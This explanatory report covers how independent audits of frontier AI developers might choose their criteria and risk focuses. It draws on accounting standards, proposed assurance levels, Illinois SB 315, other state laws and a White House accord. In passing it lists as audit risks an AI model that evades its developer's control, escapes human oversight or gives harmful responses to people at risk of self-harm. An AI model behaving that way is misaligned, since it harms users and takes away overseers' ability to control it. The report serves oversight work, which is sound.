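# Choosing what to audit in frontier AI: risk focuses and sources of audit criteria

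## What a frontier AI audit is and what its criteria must do

In a frontier AI audit, an independent outside auditor examines an AI developer's practices and its claims about safety and security. The auditor uses information that the public does not have, such as internal test results, incident reports and records of who decided what. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. A developer is a company that trains such a system or substantially extends what an existing one can do, not one that only builds a product on another company's model.

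Both developers and outside groups already test AI models. These tests, usually called evaluations, measure properties of a model, such as how often it completes a simulated cyberattack. An audit may use evaluations, but it also covers how the company manages the model, including who can copy it, who approves its release, and what staff do after an incident. The argument for using outside auditors is that a developer judging its own safety is also under pressure from release dates and competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit institute called AVERI in January 2026 to press for such audits.

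The auditor verifies a developer's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. If a developer states that it tested a model for two days before release, the auditor checks whether it did and whether two days of testing is enough. The claim can be true even if the testing was inadequate. The auditor can take most of the criteria for verifying a claim from the claim itself, but the criteria for judging a practice must come from somewhere else, and for frontier AI they are often hard to find.

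### Subject, criterion and evidence

A trained model is made up of numerical parameters called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. If an auditor reported that a developer "controls access to its model weights well", nobody could check that finding or act on it.

A usable version, also invented, has a subject, a criterion and evidence. The subject is the system that stored the weights of one named model from July to September. The criterion is that no employee copies weights out of storage unless a second employee has approved the copy beforehand. The evidence is the storage log, which lists 240 copies, three of them without approval. The auditor can therefore report that the developer did not meet the criterion. Without the criterion, three unapproved copies in 240 might be seen as good discipline or as three opportunities for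 theft. If the report doesn't state its subject, readers may assume that the finding covers every model the company holds. The auditor also needs evidence, because otherwise the report only repeats what the company said.

Accountants have worked out these ideas in detail. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international rules for the profession. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance work on anything other than historical financial information, such as a sustainability report, compliance with a law, or the operation of a company's internal controls. The standard defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". It also distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. For example, a log with 240 entries is plenty of evidence, but its quality is poor if the people being audited can edit it.

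The same text describes two kinds of engagement that nearly parallel the two jobs of a frontier AI audit. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Both kinds need criteria, because without them any conclusion is "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". Even with good criteria, evaluators can disagree. In the board's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, and they could reach different results about the same shop. An audit report therefore has to disclose its choice of criteria.

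### Five qualities of suitable criteria

Before accepting an engagement, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 must determine that the criteria have five qualities. The middle column below paraphrases the IAASB's definitions, and the failures are invented examples.

| Quality | What it requires | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the report's intended users make decisions | Counting safety staff, when the user wants to know whether the model can help an attacker |
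| Completeness | The result omits no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | A security criterion that covers the public product and leaves out the servers holding the weights |
| Reliability | Different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results | "Safeguards must be adequate" |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | A pass mark that the developer set after seeing its model's score |
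| Understandability | The intended users can understand the result | A minimum of 0.62 on an internal index that nobody outside the company can interpret |

Reliability is probably the hardest of these qualities to achieve for frontier AI. The board rules out "vague descriptions of expectations", but much writing about AI safety consists of statements such as "safeguards should be robust" or "testing should be thorough". Even a precise criterion can give inconsistent results if the outcome depends on the auditor's skill. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) restates the five qualities slightly differently, expecting consistency among "similarly qualified practitioners". This difference matters for frontier AI because a skilled team may get a model to show a dangerous ability in an afternoon, while a weaker team finds nothing in a month. A criterion such as "the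 model cannot assist with a cyberattack" is therefore reliable only if it also specifies who tests the model, for how long and with what tools.

The origin of a criterion also matters. The IAASB lets auditors presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or regulation, or from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process, provided the expert bodies' criteria are relevant to what users need to know. Criteria designed for a single engagement get no such presumption, and are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its users. Users must also be able to see the criteria, or they cannot tell what a favourable conclusion means.

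If suitable criteria are missing and the parties cannot supply them, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. But if one aspect of the subject has suitable criteria, the auditor may examine that aspect alone. The report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. This is a practical option for frontier AI, since an auditor might find good criteria for access to weights and none for whether a model would deceive its users. The risk is that the developer offers only the parts where it does well. The board tells auditors to consider whether the chosen part will meet users' needs, and whether the company is leaving out more significant activities with worse results.

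### Three kinds of standard

Auditors draw criteria from many published standards, and these differ in what they require.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, checks its own work and corrects the problems it finds. It does not set a required level of safety. A catalogue of controls lists specific measures, such as two-person approval for copying weights or a filter that screens requests to a model. A performance standard specifies how good the result must be.

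For example, a dairy could have the hygiene policy, responsible officer and yearly review that a management-system standard would require. It could also have installed every thermometer and filter in a catalogue of controls, and its milk could still make people ill. Only a limit on bacteria per millilitre, together with a method for counting them, applies to the milk itself.

An unsafe AI developer can pass either of the first two kinds of standard. Under a management-system standard, the company typically sets its own objectives. It can identify a severe risk, record it, assign it to an executive and follow the proper procedure for accepting it, and its documents will all be in order. Under a catalogue of controls, the auditor confirms that the request filter exists and that staff maintain it. The filter could miss four in ten harmful requests and still pass, because the catalogue sets no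 maximum miss rate. A performance standard would set a limit, such as requiring that a team of stated skill, working for a stated number of hours, get a harmful answer in no more than a stated share of attempts.

The other two kinds are still useful, because a performance test describes the model only on the day of the test, and a developer without orderly management may change the filter the following week. But a certificate of one kind should not be read as if it were another. In the IAASB's example, measuring a company against criteria produces the statement that its internal control "operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria". If the XYZ criteria set no required level of safety, an auditor who confirms that statement has not confirmed that the company is safe.

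Rules for certifiers are separate from the standards themselves, though readers can easily confuse the two. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, for example, specifies who may audit and certify organisations' AI management systems. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), ISO/IEC 42006 governs the impartiality of certification bodies but does not address evidence.

### How much confidence an audit gives

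Two auditors can apply the same criterion but do very different amounts of work to support their conclusions. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example, that the developer enforced two-person approval throughout the quarter. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a conclusion in negative form, such as that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the developer failed to enforce two-person approval.

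Reasonable assurance requires more work than limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to assess the design of the relevant controls and to confirm, by doing more than asking staff, that the company has put them in place. If the auditor relies on those controls, the auditor must also test whether they work in operation. Limited assurance must still raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

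Under the board's rules, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, so an AI developer should not be able to get a lighter report by withholding records. The rules also make the suitability of criteria independent of the level of assurance, so a criterion that is too vague for a thorough audit cannot be used in a quick one.

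A scale for frontier AI, published in January 2026, has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how long the audit lasts and how much access the auditor has. Black-box access means sending a model requests and reading its answers. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights. Grey-box access is between the two.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
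|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information; written statements from the company | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; interviews across several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
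| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; full access for several separate audit teams; inspections of buildings at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

For the invented criterion about copying weights, an AAL-1 auditor would probably rely on the company's written statement that the approval rule exists. An AAL-2 auditor could read a sample of approvals and interview the people who gave them, but would assume that nobody is actively hiding anything. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the records continuously and could catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even when a company with ample resources is determined to cheat. It was designed for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement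 between the United States and China.

The designers proposed AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their cost estimates, which they called very uncertain, were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels. They conceded that some other professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive called for in the existing literature.

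Access to staff may matter more than the volume of documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a million documents can get no more done than auditors with none, because they primarily need access to staff. On that view, the interviews at AAL-2 are worth more than its larger volume of documents.

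None of the four levels supplies a criterion. Even with years of unrestricted access and a great deal of evidence, an auditor who measures a developer against "adequate safeguards" will not reach a defensible finding.

### Whether agreed criteria exist

In January 2026, no set of audit criteria for frontier AI was universally accepted or detailed enough to audit against. This appears to have remained true through the year, as Krywko reported in September that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the research on auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 distinct qualities, and their criteria varied significantly. Over 66 percent of the audits it reviewed were concepts or proposals. The review covers AI systems in general, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier developers,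 but it gives no sign of a settled method that they could borrow.

Most of what appeared in 2026 was rules for auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body concerned with outside testing of AI, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes AEF-1 as a way for evaluators to show that they worked with a baseline level of independence, access and transparency. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who keep full editorial control and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Such rules make findings more trustworthy, but they do not specify how well a developer must protect its weights or how much help a model may give with a cyberattack.

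Criteria for audits have not kept up with demand. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and an accord that the White House released in September 2026 already calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may do the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

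SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the developer has settled its own standards for the controls being audited.

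## What laws and pledges already put in the audit

An auditor planning a frontier AI audit first has to find out which parts of it a law or pledge has already settled. The only US law that requires such an audit is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but do not require an outside audit. In an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies pledged to bring in an external auditor, and in December they agreed on dates.

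| Instrument | Who it covers | What an auditor must examine | Against what | From when | What it leaves to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with group revenue above $500 million | Compliance with Section 10 of the Act; internal controls | Section 10 and, through it, the developer's own framework; nothing stated for internal controls | 1 January 2028, then yearly | Technical criteria, the period covered, the assurance level, the meaning of "substantially complied" |
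| California SB 53 | Much the same developers | Nothing: no audit duty | Not applicable | In force since January 2026 | Whether to use the published framework as a source of criteria |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Nothing: no audit duty | Not applicable | 1 January 2027 | The same choice as in California |
| White House accord (voluntary) | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic | Whether controls and monitoring operate as intended | The company's intentions, then its own minimum standards | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; standards by 31 January 2027 | Nearly everything, including when to finish |

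### Which developers and risks Illinois covers

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The audit duty falls only on a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An auditor therefore has to check these figures first. For example, a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations in the original training run and 5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning qualifies, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. An auditor who followed the Act alone would leave out a model that reached the same abilities with half the computing power.

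The required framework covers "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that gave dangerous medical advice in thousands of separate conversations would not meet this definition, so Illinois law does not put that kind of harm in the audit, though an auditor may still want to examine it.

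### What the Illinois audit must examine

Illinois's AI safety law requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Two law firm summaries don't match this scope exactly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual audit of developers' compliance, without limiting it to any part of the Act. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes audits that verify compliance with the developer's own safety framework.

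Section 10 includes the framework, so Freeman Mathis & Gary's summary is right as far as it goes. A large developer must write a framework, publish it, implement it and comply with it. But the section also contains other duties that the auditor has to check:

- The developer reviews the framework at least once a year, and publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.
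- It sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- It makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

The compulsory audit does not cover three sets of duties because they are elsewhere in the Act: the reporting of critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Section 15), the yearly disclosure statement and fee (Section 18), and the protection of whistleblowers (Section 20). The limit looks deliberate, because the subsection that creates the audit uses the broader phrase "this Act" when referring to published materials.

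Section 17 is the one piece of evidence for the wider reading. It lets a developer follow a federal regime instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal regime requires outside audits of both catastrophic-risk assessment and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit did not cover incident reporting. Still, the sentence that creates the audit duty is the better guide to what the duty covers. An auditor could treat Section 10 as compulsory and offer to examine Sections 15 and 20 as well, marking them as additions in the scope statement.

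In practice the boundary is less sharp than it looks, because the framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that learns of an incident on Monday and tells the state on Friday has broken Section 15, but the auditor has to report the delay as a deviation from Section 10 only if the developer promised faster reporting in its framework.

The framework must address ten topics, and the auditor cannot drop any of them:

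1. how the developer incorporates outside standards;
2. the capability thresholds it uses;
3. the mitigations it applies;
4. its review of assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. how it updates the framework;
7. the security of unreleased model weights;
8. its response to critical safety incidents;
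9. its internal governance;
10. the risks of internal deployment, including a model that gets around oversight.

Internal deployment appears twice in this list and again in the regular summaries to the state. An audit that covered only products on sale would therefore not meet the Act's requirements.

### Auditing standards without a safety yardstick

The third party must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase for AI or name a body whose standards count. Whichever standards the auditor picks will govern planning, evidence and reporting, but they will not contain criteria for AI safety, such as a maximum failure rate for a safety filter. ISAE 3000, for instance, has no such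 criteria.

Section 10 does not fill this gap, because most of its requirements cover what a developer must describe and do, not how safe the result must be. The clearest example is that the Act requires developers to define thresholds without saying where to put them. Suppose one developer's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model completes 30 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and another's sets the figure at 90 percent. If each company then trains a model that completes 60 percent, only the first must add safeguards, though the models are equally dangerous and both companies can comply with the Act.

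The Act similarly requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deciding to release a model. An auditor can check the minutes to see whether the review took place, who attended and what evidence they had. But if the reviewers judged weak safeguards to be adequate, the Act gives the auditor no standard for overruling them.

The auditor's report must also include a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, but the Act gives no criterion for assessing them. The auditor will have to choose a control framework from elsewhere and name it in the report. The clause also mentions senior staff responsible for "such implementation", although nothing earlier in the audit subsection refers to an implementation. Presumably it means carrying out the requirements of Section 10.

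Two further terms need to be defined before the work starts. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" and list any "material deviations", but the Act defines neither term. Publishing a framework change after 40 days instead of 30 is probably immaterial, while releasing a model without a risk assessment that the framework required is surely material. Many real cases will fall between these, and an auditor who draws the line after seeing the evidence could be accused of drawing it to suit the client.

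Freeman Mathis & Gary noted that the audit requirement was contentious among some industry groups while SB 315 was still a bill. Even without a technical standard, though, an auditor can check much of Section 10, including whether a report appeared on time, whether a summary matches the full assessment, and whether the company did what it promised in its framework.

The Act's penalties give developers a reason to promise less. If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, the state's Attorney General, and nobody else, can seek a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Precise commitments are easier to break than vague ones, and auditors can detect violations of them more easily. The Act sets no minimum level of precision to offset that incentive.

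### The auditor, the access and the report

The Act sets conditions on who may audit, though it creates no licence or register of auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling the same client other services, but the report must disclose conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them.

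The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The Illinois General Assembly did not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so an auditor would do well to put both in the contract. The auditor and developer also need to settle the restrictions on notes early, because an auditor without working papers will struggle to show later how it reached a finding.

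The Act sets no assurance level, but an auditor would find it hard to write a detailed assessment of internal controls from the company's written statements alone. AAL-2, which includes decision records and interviews, therefore seems a more realistic minimum than AAL-1.

Besides the findings on compliance and controls, the report must contain:

- an explanation of any material deviation and its rationale, with any recommendations for improvement;
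- a list of the people who took part in the audit;
- the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. The redactions could remove the audit criteria, and the Act doesn't guarantee the two state offices an unredacted copy. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating the criteria in a separate part of the report that contains no confidential detail.

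The first Illinois audits may have little evidence of compliance to examine, because the state's own duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as the audit duty. (A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.) The Act does not set the period an audit must cover or a date for the first report. An auditor who started in January 2028 could confirm that a framework was online but would have only days of evidence about compliance with it under Illinois law. Fieldwork late in the year would test compliance much better.

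### California and New York: published frameworks, no audit

DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds that the audit has "no analog in California or New York law". Developers in those two states must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but a developer that used them sparingly and said so accurately would comply.

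California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the news site The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The laws also set different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An auditor who checks incident reporting for a developer active in both states has to name the law behind each finding, because a report filed after five days would be on time in California but late in New York.

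Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, along with parts of the European Union's AI Act, as mainly requiring developers to assess risks and disclose what they do about them. It describes the Illinois bill as a move towards verification. California already requires developers to publish a framework, so an auditor working in 2026 or 2027 can check the public promises in it well before any Illinois audit begins. An auditor could also use the commitments in the EU's code of practice.

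### How outside standards enter a framework

Under the first of the ten topics in Illinois, a developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The developer does not have to adopt any particular standard, and the Illinois General Assembly named none.

The effect depends almost entirely on the sentence that the developer writes. Consider two invented versions:

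- "We consider relevant international standards when we update our security practices." The auditor can ask for evidence that somebody considered them, and a dated memo might be enough.
- "We apply every access control in standard X to all servers that store frontier model weights." The auditor can now take standard X, list its access controls and test each one on each server.

In the second version, standard X becomes a legal criterion because the developer has written it into its framework, and Section 10 requires the developer to comply with that framework. If three servers lack a control, the developer has deviated from its framework and may also have made a misleading statement about it. In the first version, standard X remains optional. The auditor can still use it as a comparison, but failing to meet it would not show that the developer had broken the Act.

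Early in the audit, the auditor should sort every mention of an outside standard in the framework by its verb. If the developer says it will "apply" or "comply with" a standard, the auditor can test that commitment. "Consider" and "draw on" leave very little to test. "Align with" falls somewhere between, so the auditor should ask the developer in writing which of the standard's clauses it means.

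### The White House accord

President Trump signed the one-page accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

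*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes the accord's call for "four layers of controls and auditing": internal controls, teams that operate them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (AFP, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas for "robust internal controls", along with a request that companies keep their AI systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". The accord is not known to name any other risk focuses, and an auditor working under it should cover all of these.

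The accord is less clear about what the outsider must do. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, reports that it calls for an external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's control and monitoring systems are operating as intended. A firm that only tests models, and never looks at how the company is run, might count as an evaluator. The company also decides what its systems are intended to do, so a filter designed to catch six in ten harmful requests is operating as intended if it catches six in ten. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

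The September text had no dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" before the end of 2026. By 31 December, each company is to announce how it will implement technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan pointed out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

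The December wording could mean that the auditor monitors model safety, or that the internal team monitors it and the auditor checks the team. Stan's summary of the commitments assigns monitoring to the internal team, which is the more sensible reading and fits the September accord better. The contract should rule out monitoring by the auditor, because the auditor would then be auditing its own work and would be less independent.

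### Hiring the auditor before the standards are due

ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria before an auditor accepts the work, so an auditor hired on 31 December cannot properly agree to report on standards the company has not yet written. The accord does not require anyone to follow ISAE 3000, but an auditor who accepts the work anyway risks promising a conclusion based on criteria that the client will write later.

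The order also creates a risk of bias. In the invented case of the 240 copies of model weights, three lacked a second approval. Suppose the auditor mentions those three to management in mid-January, and on 31 January the company adopts a minimum standard requiring two approvals for at least 98 percent of copies. The company passes with 98.75 percent, but the criterion is no longer neutral, even though nobody has falsified anything.

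An auditor appointed early can read the draft standards and point out any that nobody could test, such as "monitoring must be robust", while the company can still change them. It can also start immediately on matters that already have criteria, such as the promises in the published framework. The contract could make that work the first stage and begin the second only if the new standards are suitable. The auditor should not write the standards itself, and should keep its test results from management until the company has adopted them.

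The board committee faces a similar difficulty because its first meeting and the minimum standards share a target date. At a meeting on 31 January, members could learn whether the standards exist and whether their design looks sensible, but not whether the controls meet those standards over time, because there would be no record yet. An auditor asked for a conclusion at that meeting should limit it to design.

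The Illinois audit duty starts eleven months later. By then, four of the accord's steps may have produced useful records, including internal reports, board minutes and a first external assessment. But an auditor who helped write a developer's minimum standards in January 2027 would have to disclose that work as a conflict of interest in an Illinois report, and might not qualify as independent.

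## Ranking the risks and deciding which parts of the company to examine

Laws and pledges set only a minimum scope, so the auditor still has to choose most of what to examine. The choice should start from a long list of risks, because nobody will rate or test a risk that is missing from it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who also devised the four AI Assurance Levels, sort the risks into four categories in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The last three columns of the table give their reading of how far existing texts cover each category.

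| Category | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons development, fraud, disinformation | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | Deleting critical files; escaping human control | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of model weights or customer data; sabotage of a model | Fully | Fully | Fully |
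| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot; facilitation of self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The similar Illinois law came later and would presumably get the same entries as California's and New York's. "Fully" means that a text deals with the category, whether or not it sets a required level of safety. An auditor who picked focuses from this table alone would favour information security, because every text covers it, and neglect emotional dependence, regardless of where people get hurt.

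The list leaves out structural risks, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI, or an economy becoming more vulnerable to power cuts because so much of it runs on AI. Brundage and colleagues limit the list to harms that follow directly from a company's action or inaction. This limit makes sense for an audit because one developer's records would contain little evidence about either example.

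Each category is too wide to rate as a single item. "Unintended system behaviour" includes both a coding assistant that deletes a folder and a model that resists human oversight. Some other classifications give loss of control its own category. The auditor therefore has to break the categories into specific risks and state, for each one, who or what causes the harm, through which system, and with what result.

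### What a check against 300 incidents can show

Brundage and colleagues compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies mainly on news reports. The four categories covered every entry except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning.

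This is reasonable evidence that the list has no large gap among the harms that reach the news. But the categories are so broad that most accidents would fit somewhere, and the check doesn't help rank the risks. It also covers only about ten months, assuming the 300 entries accumulated at the 2025 rate of 362 incidents a year reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A kind of catastrophe that happens once in ten years on average has only about an 8 percent chance of occurring in a given ten-month period, so its absence from the 300 entries is almost no evidence that the risk is small.

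Theft of model weights is hard to find in such a record because a competent thief leaves nothing for a journalist to report. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, and think there are probably many cases the public does not know about.

Even for harms that do reach the news, a count of incidents can mislead. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a use does harm. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, co-wrote both papers.

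To show the size of the gap, their case study estimates how many times US users sought support from AI systems over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the systems encouraged these or failed to discourage them. The figures are rough because the study extends OpenAI's published numbers to all chatbots.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | About 4 million | About 12 million |
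| Conversations with a harmful response | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60 percent to a third. An auditor could not have learned either fact from 14 database entries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly finds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce an event that anyone can report.

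Ranking risks by the number of reported incidents would distort an audit. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35 percent of reported incidents, and 329 of those 426 incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 2 percent of all incidents happened before a system's release. An auditor who divided their time in those proportions would spend weeks on scams and a day or two on everything that happens inside the company.

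*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a clean public record means less for a developer that the press seldom covers. The number of news reports listed for an incident is also a poor guide to its importance because, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), it often depends on how many reports one prolific contributor chose to submit.

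Developers know about more incidents than they publish. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that a company that records harm its AI caused may have to give that record to people suing it. Many companies instead keep user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which contain similar information without calling it harm. An auditor who asks only for "incidents" may receive a very short list, so auditors should also ask for these other records by name.

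### A broad scope or only catastrophes

The state laws concentrate on catastrophes, and auditors have good reason to do the same. Few people have the necessary skills, and courts can deal with many ordinary harms afterward. McGregor cites a jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. No lawsuit can undo the release of an engineered pathogen, so checking beforehand matters much more for that risk.

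One reason for a broad scope is that some harms are already happening. Four million bad responses to people at risk of self-harm could matter a great deal even if no single incident meets a legal definition of catastrophe. Common failures also provide evidence about rare ones. If the same staff handle reports of self-harm and reports of cyberattacks, and they take three weeks to act on reports of self-harm, an auditor learns something about how they would handle a report of a cyberattack.

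These arguments support listing many risks but examining only some of them. The auditor can rate every risk, reserve some time for the catastrophic ones, and spend the rest on whichever risks rank highest. The audit report should then name the risks the auditor did not examine and explain why.

### Six factors for rating a risk

Companies' internal auditors already have a procedure for ranking risks and choosing what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) adapts it to AI developers. The auditors list the risks, rate them by likelihood and impact, identify which parts of the company control them, and propose an audit plan to the board. They put the most effort into the areas where the most risk remains after accounting for the company's controls.

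If no independent party has tested a control, an outside auditor should rate the risk as though the control might not work. Otherwise a developer that is wrongly confident in its controls will push its worst risks down the list.

The auditor should rank risks first by severity and likelihood. Severity includes how many people the harm would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. For likelihood, the auditor should record where the estimate came from, since a score of "3" doesn't show whether it is based on a measured rate or an expert's guess. Mengesha and colleagues use four grades of evidence for their own estimates: direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, expert judgement, and no estimate. They give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. An auditor facing a range that wide should write "unknown" instead of giving the risk the lowest score.

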